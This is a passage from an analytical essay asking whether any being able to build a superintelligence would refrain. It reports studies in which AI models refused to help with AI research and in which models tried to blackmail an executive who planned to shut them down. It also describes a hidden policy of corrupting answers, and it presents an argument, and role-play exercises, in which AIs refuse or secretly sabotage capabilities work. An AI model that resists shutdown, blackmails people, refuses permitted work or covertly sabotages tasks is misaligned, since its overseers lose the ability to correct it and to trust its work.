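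Other differences make refusal less likely. Suppose an AI cares only about whether the future fits its aims. If *p* is the chance of such a future when it builds a successor, and *q* is the chance when it refuses, it should build if

*p* > *q*

Suppose *p* is 30 percent. If refusing would leave the AI in control of its own future, *q* might be 60 percent, and the AI should refuse. But AI companies regularly replace their models. If the company would respond by having another system build the successor, *q* might be only 10 percent, and the AI should build because, like the builder aged 70, it has little to lose. The AI understands the danger equally well in both cases.

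Developers can also train a model not to refuse. If a model objects, a company can retrain it or go back to an earlier version that did not. Anthropic had no such option when Coxon decided that the work was too dangerous. Over time, these practices would favour models that help to build their successors, whatever a free and well-informed AI would choose.

Some of these differences make an AI more likely than humans to refuse, others make it less likely, and nobody knows how large they are. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* argues that people lack clear frameworks for thinking about where recursive self-improvement is likely to lead. The human case has at least been observed, and it counts against the idea that foresight alone is enough to make an AI refuse.

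### How current models behave

Some models refuse to help with AI research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute placed four models in simulations where each worked as a research assistant inside an AI company. The models had to help change, improve or monitor an AI, which was sometimes the model itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused. Claude Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and GPT-5 did not show similar refusals.

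The reasons the models gave only partly fit Salib's argument. They sometimes objected to research that would make a model less inclined to preserve itself or report wrongdoing, which could mean they wanted later models to keep these traits. But they were much more willing to help with ordinary improvements, such as better performance in mathematics, though an AI that feared a more capable successor should have objected to those too.

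Sometimes the models said that an AI should not take part in its own training without proper human approval, which is a reason to leave the decision to people rather than a fear of being replaced. Souly and colleagues also compared research on the model itself with research on a different model and found no overall difference in refusals, though a model might still have expected the other one to replace it. They found no sabotage, but the models could often tell these scenarios from real use, so the models might behave differently in real work.

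In other experiments, models have sometimes resisted being shut down. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) describes a test of 16 models in a simulated company, where an AI learned from emails that an executive planned to shut it down. Several models tried to blackmail the executive. In another test, models resisted more when researchers told them they would never run again. The researchers had designed these situations to provoke such behaviour, and in the blackmail test they had removed less harmful options. The results suggest that a model can act to preserve itself, which is one part of Salib's argument, but none of these models was deciding whether to build a successor.

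Whether a successor threatens an AI may depend on what the AI considers itself to be. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five open models on short dialogues about what "I" refers to. Different versions learned to identify with their weights, a single running process, their whole family of models, their goal or their preferences. The dialogues contained no wishes, but each version became more likely to protect what it identified with. For example, the versions that identified with their weights rejected a plan to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models.

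The original models almost never counted an identical copy as themselves, which somewhat supports Salib's view that copies could be rivals. The versions that identified with their weights counted the copy as themselves in 70 percent of responses. They agreed to let it replace them in 74 percent, compared with 18 percent for an unrelated system. When Hao and Ho gave models control over a successor, those that identified with something that can exist in many places tended to build the successor as a continuation of themselves.

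An AI like this could see a successor as its own future and so have a reason to build it. Salib could reply that an AI may want a successor to carry on its aims but be unable to ensure that it does, so a careful AI would still wait. But the experiment shows that a little training can change what a model treats as a loss. The models made these choices in written scenarios, and none built a real successor.

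In June 2026, Anthropic tried to make Claude less useful for building rival AI. *Anthropic ввела в Claude тихий саботаж разработки моделей машинного обучения* (2026) quotes a system card passage saying that hidden measures would limit Claude's help with tasks such as designing AI chips and training systems for frontier models. Anthropic estimated that the measures would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) objected to a model that silently corrupts its answers, and he reports that Anthropic backed down after widespread outrage from researchers. Anthropic, not Claude, chose to limit this help, and Claude continued to help the company build its own models.

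The plateau Salib predicted has not appeared. METR finds that the tasks AI can complete are rapidly getting longer, while AI does more of the research. The prediction could still hold, because it concerns AI that matches people at every kind of intellectual work and has some influence over what happens. But current models show little sign of the general unwillingness to build their successors that he expects.

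### Whether AIs should refuse

*AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* argues that AIs ought to refuse this work even if most currently don't. A model that helps build a better one is helping to replace itself, and its developers will try to give the replacement whatever aims suit them. The companies that move fastest will probably take the least care over alignment. Even an AI that cares nothing for humans could lose out if uncontrolled competition determines what kind of AI survives.

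Commenters on the essay describe exercises in which people played the parts of governments, companies and AIs. In one, AIs whose aims conflicted with human ones refused to start an intelligence explosion because they did not expect to control the result. In another, an American AI stopped working on new capabilities until its company put people the AI trusted in charge, but it was willing to sabotage China's progress. These exercises show that people find such refusals believable, and that an AI could use a refusal to gain power.

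Refusing can also reduce safety. People may need AI to help them solve alignment, and an AI that decides for itself which research to allow is harder to correct if its judgement is bad. It also matters a great deal whether the AI refuses openly. Declining and explaining why warns people and leaves the decision to them, whereas secretly adding bugs, as Salib imagines, takes the decision away from them. Developers would have good reason to treat an AI that did this as dangerous, even if it was right about the risk.

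A more limited rule would let an AI help build a successor only if the successor will follow certain principles, including this rule. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers this rule as a way for the United States to assure other countries that its AI and its successors will never help to trample on them. Nobody can yet steer a single model that reliably, and steering many generations would presumably be harder. If the rule did work, people might be unable to correct a mistake in the original principles, because every later system would refuse to help build a successor without them.

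## Whether the argument undermines itself

According to the refraining argument, if a person, species or AI can build a superintelligence, it would also foresee the danger. But foreseeing the danger requires understanding what will come out of the building process, which is a different skill from setting up a process that produces a capable system. Brewers, for example, made beer skillfully for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive.

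Defenders of the ability argument tend to claim that makers must understand whatever makes a mind intelligent. If so, anyone able to build a mind could probably also foresee what it would do. But AI developers have built highly capable models whose mechanisms they only partly understand. This makes a superintelligence look easier to build, but it also removes a reason to expect its builders to know what they are making.

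### Two senses of "intelligence"

In its shortest form, the refraining argument is:

1. Any being that can create a superintelligence is highly intelligent.
2. Any highly intelligent being would see the danger and refrain.
3. So any being that can create a superintelligence would refrain.

| Meaning of "intelligent" | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Does 3 follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good at building | True | False, because a good builder may not foresee the result | Yes, but from a false premise |
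| Good at understanding what it builds | Probably false, judging by current AI | More plausible, if the being also cares about the danger | Yes, but from a doubtful premise |
| Building in premise 1, understanding in premise 2 | True | More plausible | No |

The argument is persuasive mainly when the word changes meaning halfway through, and then the conclusion does not follow. A defender can reply that, unlike current AI, a superintelligence may be impossible to build without understanding it. Since nobody has built one, this could be true. But it is a separate claim that needs evidence, and the history of machine learning gives it little support.

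*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) makes a similar objection to the standard argument that AI threatens humanity. One premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The other is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Müller and Cannon think the premise about control needs general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, and so includes the ability to reflect on goals and revise them. They think the premise about goals is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving the goals a system already has.

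In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent AI that wants only to win at Go could consider whether killing everyone would be bad. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins" to this AI, it will conclude that killing everyone is not bad in itself, and more intelligence will only help it avoid mistakes about this. Similarly, an AI that wants paper clips would judge a new aim by how many paper clips would result from adopting it, so it would usually keep its current aim. Häggström leaves open whether objective moral truths, if there are any, could change this.

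A defender of the refraining argument might try the same reply and use "intelligence" throughout to mean skill at achieving one's aims. Foresight helps with almost any aim, so a being that is excellent at achieving its aims in general would foresee most dangers to them. But premise 1 then becomes doubtful, because the builder of a superintelligence only has to be good at building it, even though the superintelligence itself is by definition good at nearly everything. An engineer who is brilliant at training networks and poor at everything else is not highly intelligent in this sense, but might still build a superintelligence.

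Premise 2 is also uncertain in this sense, because a being's ability to predict the future does not determine what it wants. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that minds that are very good at predicting the world tend to make similar predictions, since there is only one world to predict, while minds that are very good at steering the world often steer it toward different outcomes. Two builders could therefore agree that a superintelligence would take control but disagree about whether to let it.

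### Seeing the danger in outline

The best way to repair the argument is to require less understanding. Brewers knew that beer makes people drunk without knowing how fermentation works, and a builder might likewise know that a superintelligence is dangerous without knowing how it works. The builder only has to reason that a far more capable system, with aims that may differ from the builder's, could take control. Turing saw this in 1951, decades before anyone trained a large language model, when he wrote in a passage Häggström quotes that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control".

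This repair seems right but incomplete. The danger is much easier to understand in outline than the methods for building a superintelligence, so most able builders would probably understand it. But they could do so without knowing how large the risk is. Brewers knew how strong their beer was because they had drunk earlier batches, but a builder has no earlier superintelligence to learn from. Two builders who both understand the danger may therefore still make opposite decisions.

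An outline doesn't include the timing either. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030, and he named human extinction as a possible result. He thought the event might surprise even the researchers who caused it, and imagined them protesting, "We were just tweaking some parameters".

A builder that would never knowingly create a superintelligence could create one by accident. Suppose that exactly one of its next 20 training runs will produce a superintelligence, and that each run is equally likely to be the one. The builder will stop when the next run has at least a 10 percent chance of producing it. The first run has a 1 in 20 chance. If none of the earlier runs produces it, the second has a 1 in 19 chance, and the tenth has a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9 percent. The builder stops before the eleventh, which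 would have a 1 in 10 chance. Each run the builder allows has less than a 10 percent chance of producing a superintelligence, but the ten runs together have a 50 percent chance.

### Predicting a more intelligent mind

If humans are not intelligent enough to build a superintelligence, any being that can build one is probably more intelligent than the people who predict that it would choose not to. Vinge met this difficulty when he tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it and told him that neither he nor anyone else could write such a story.

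Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* generalizes the point that Deep Blue's builders could not predict its moves. In any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. The principle does not apply to noughts and crosses, which people can learn to play perfectly. A commenter points out that someone with enough time could work through a chess program's calculations by hand, so the principle must be about what an agent can predict in practice.

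Yudkowsky replies that people can still predict what a more intelligent mind will achieve if they know its aims. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he imagines Kasparov playing against an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, so in any position he would guess the same move for either. He would still expect Kasparov to win.

His other example is a visitor to a city whose friend drives them to the airport. If the route has 20 junctions with three ways to go at each, there are about 3.5 billion possible sequences of turns, and the visitor may have no idea which one the friend will choose. The visitor can still be confident of arriving if the friend wants them to catch the flight, plans well and knows the city.

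An unexpected choice is also more likely to be a good one when it comes from a more intelligent mind. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with an imaginary chess player, RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random using the probabilities that a person playing Deep Blue assigns to Deep Blue's possible moves. The person's forecast of the next move is then the same for both opponents. But an unexpected move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder, while one by Deep Blue is probably better than the move the person expected.

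If a being with much better judgement than people built a superintelligence, those who had expected it to refrain should infer that it had probably found a good reason to build one, such as a way to make it safe. This explanation is more likely than its having missed a danger that they could see.

### A choice or an outcome

To say that such a being "would refrain" is to predict a choice. People could predict from its aims that it will protect what it cares about, but refraining is only one way to achieve that outcome. It might instead build a superintelligence that shares its aims, or first make itself intelligent enough to build one.

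The visitor can predict the turns as well as the arrival if only one road leads to the airport. Similarly, a defender of the refraining argument can predict the being's choice by showing that refraining is the only way to stay safe. The defender could also say that the predicted outcome is a world without a superintelligence. That works if the being wants such a world for its own sake, but assuming this is close to assuming the conclusion.

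Predicting an outcome still requires knowing the being's aims. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that this requirement is circular for AI systems. Training can give a system an aim that nobody intended, as it did with the AI that went on collecting useless keys, and developers can't tell which aim a system has learned unless they can already predict what it will do.

The charge of circularity seems too strong, because people often infer someone's aims from past behaviour and use them to predict new behaviour, as chess fans do with Kasparov. But the inference is less reliable when both the mind and the situation are unfamiliar, which could well be the case for a being about to create a superintelligence.

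Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that no intelligent being can be certain how its own deliberation will end before it deliberates. If a simple rule gave the answer in advance, the being could apply the rule to itself and skip the deliberation. "Any sufficiently intelligent being will refrain" is such a rule. They rely on intuition rather than proof, and they accept that people can predict what they will probably do, for example that they won't have ice cream for dinner. A defender could therefore still say that able beings would probably refrain, but that is too weak for the refraining argument, which has to hold for any able being.

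### Ants and anteater farms

A more intelligent being may also have options that never occur to the people predicting its choice. In seven short memoirs by humans, Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* illustrates this by imagining that ants had somehow got humans to serve their interests.

In one memoir, the humans get great satisfaction from killing anteaters near ant colonies. They cover much of the land with anteater farms and release the animals next to the colonies to spear them, but some of the anteaters eat a lot of ants before they die. In another memoir, the humans are allowed to do only things that ants can recognize, such as leading an infected ant away from its colony. When a fungus spreads, this rule prevents them from developing a treatment, and many colonies collapse. In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they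 understood what humans understand, and decides that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light.

Conitzer uses this example to discuss how people could instruct a superintelligence, but it also applies to prediction. An ant that knew how much these humans enjoyed killing anteaters might predict that anteaters would soon be rare. It would be wrong, even though it understood what the humans wanted, because it could not conceive of a farm. People who ask whether a more intelligent being would build a superintelligence or refrain may likewise be leaving out options they cannot conceive of. Nobody can give a direct example of such an option, because people can conceive of any option they can describe.

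The comparison with ants may exaggerate the problem. A being only just able to build a superintelligence might be only slightly more intelligent than people, in which case predicting its choices would be more like predicting those of a brilliant colleague. Vinge's later *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* also describes what lies beyond superhuman intelligence as "less knowable/predictable than before" rather than unknowable.

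The refraining argument would fail even if no being could predict anything about a mind more intelligent than itself, because no builder could then foresee that a superintelligence would be dangerous.

### Who ends up building

Even if most able beings would refrain, the ones that build are not a random sample. Imagine 100 species that are all able to build a superintelligence. Ninety are cautious, and each has a 5 percent chance of building one. The other ten are incautious, and each has a 90 percent chance. The expected number of builders is

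90 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.9 = 4.5 + 9 = 13.5

Only a tenth of the species are incautious, but they make up nine of the expected 13.5 builders, or two thirds. That share depends on how much more likely incautious species are than cautious ones to build a superintelligence.

| Chance that a cautious species builds | Expected number of builders | Share of builders that are incautious |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 10% |
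| 5% | 13.5 | 67% |
| 1% | 9.9 | 91% |
| 0% | 9 | 100% |

The better the refraining argument describes the cautious species, the more likely any given builder is to be incautious. Even if all 90 cautious species refrained, the expected number of builders would fall only from 13.5 to 9.

All 100 species in the example are equally able, so building a dangerous superintelligence is evidence of low caution, not evidence that a species was too unintelligent to see the danger. If the example also included 900 species that could not build a superintelligence, building one would be strong evidence of high ability, because none of those 900 would be among the builders.

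A defender who says that no truly intelligent being would take such a risk may be making refraining part of the definition of "truly intelligent". In that case, the claim gives no reason to expect that beings able to build a superintelligence will refrain. It only means that those that build one will not count as truly intelligent.

A species made up of careful groups could still act as incautiously as one of the ten if those groups compete. Vinge thought, like Chalmers's audience at West Point, that work on superhuman intelligence would continue even if every government were in deadly fear of it, because a ban would only ensure that somebody else got it first.

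The selection for incautious builders is strongest at the start. If the chances of 5 and 90 percent apply to each century, then after 20 centuries about 58 of the 90 cautious species and all ten incautious ones will probably have built a superintelligence. Cautious species would then make up about 85 percent of the builders, and they may have used the extra time to learn how to build safely. This does not help if the 100 candidates are companies or countries on a single planet, because the first to succeed would probably be incautious and its superintelligence could affect everyone else.
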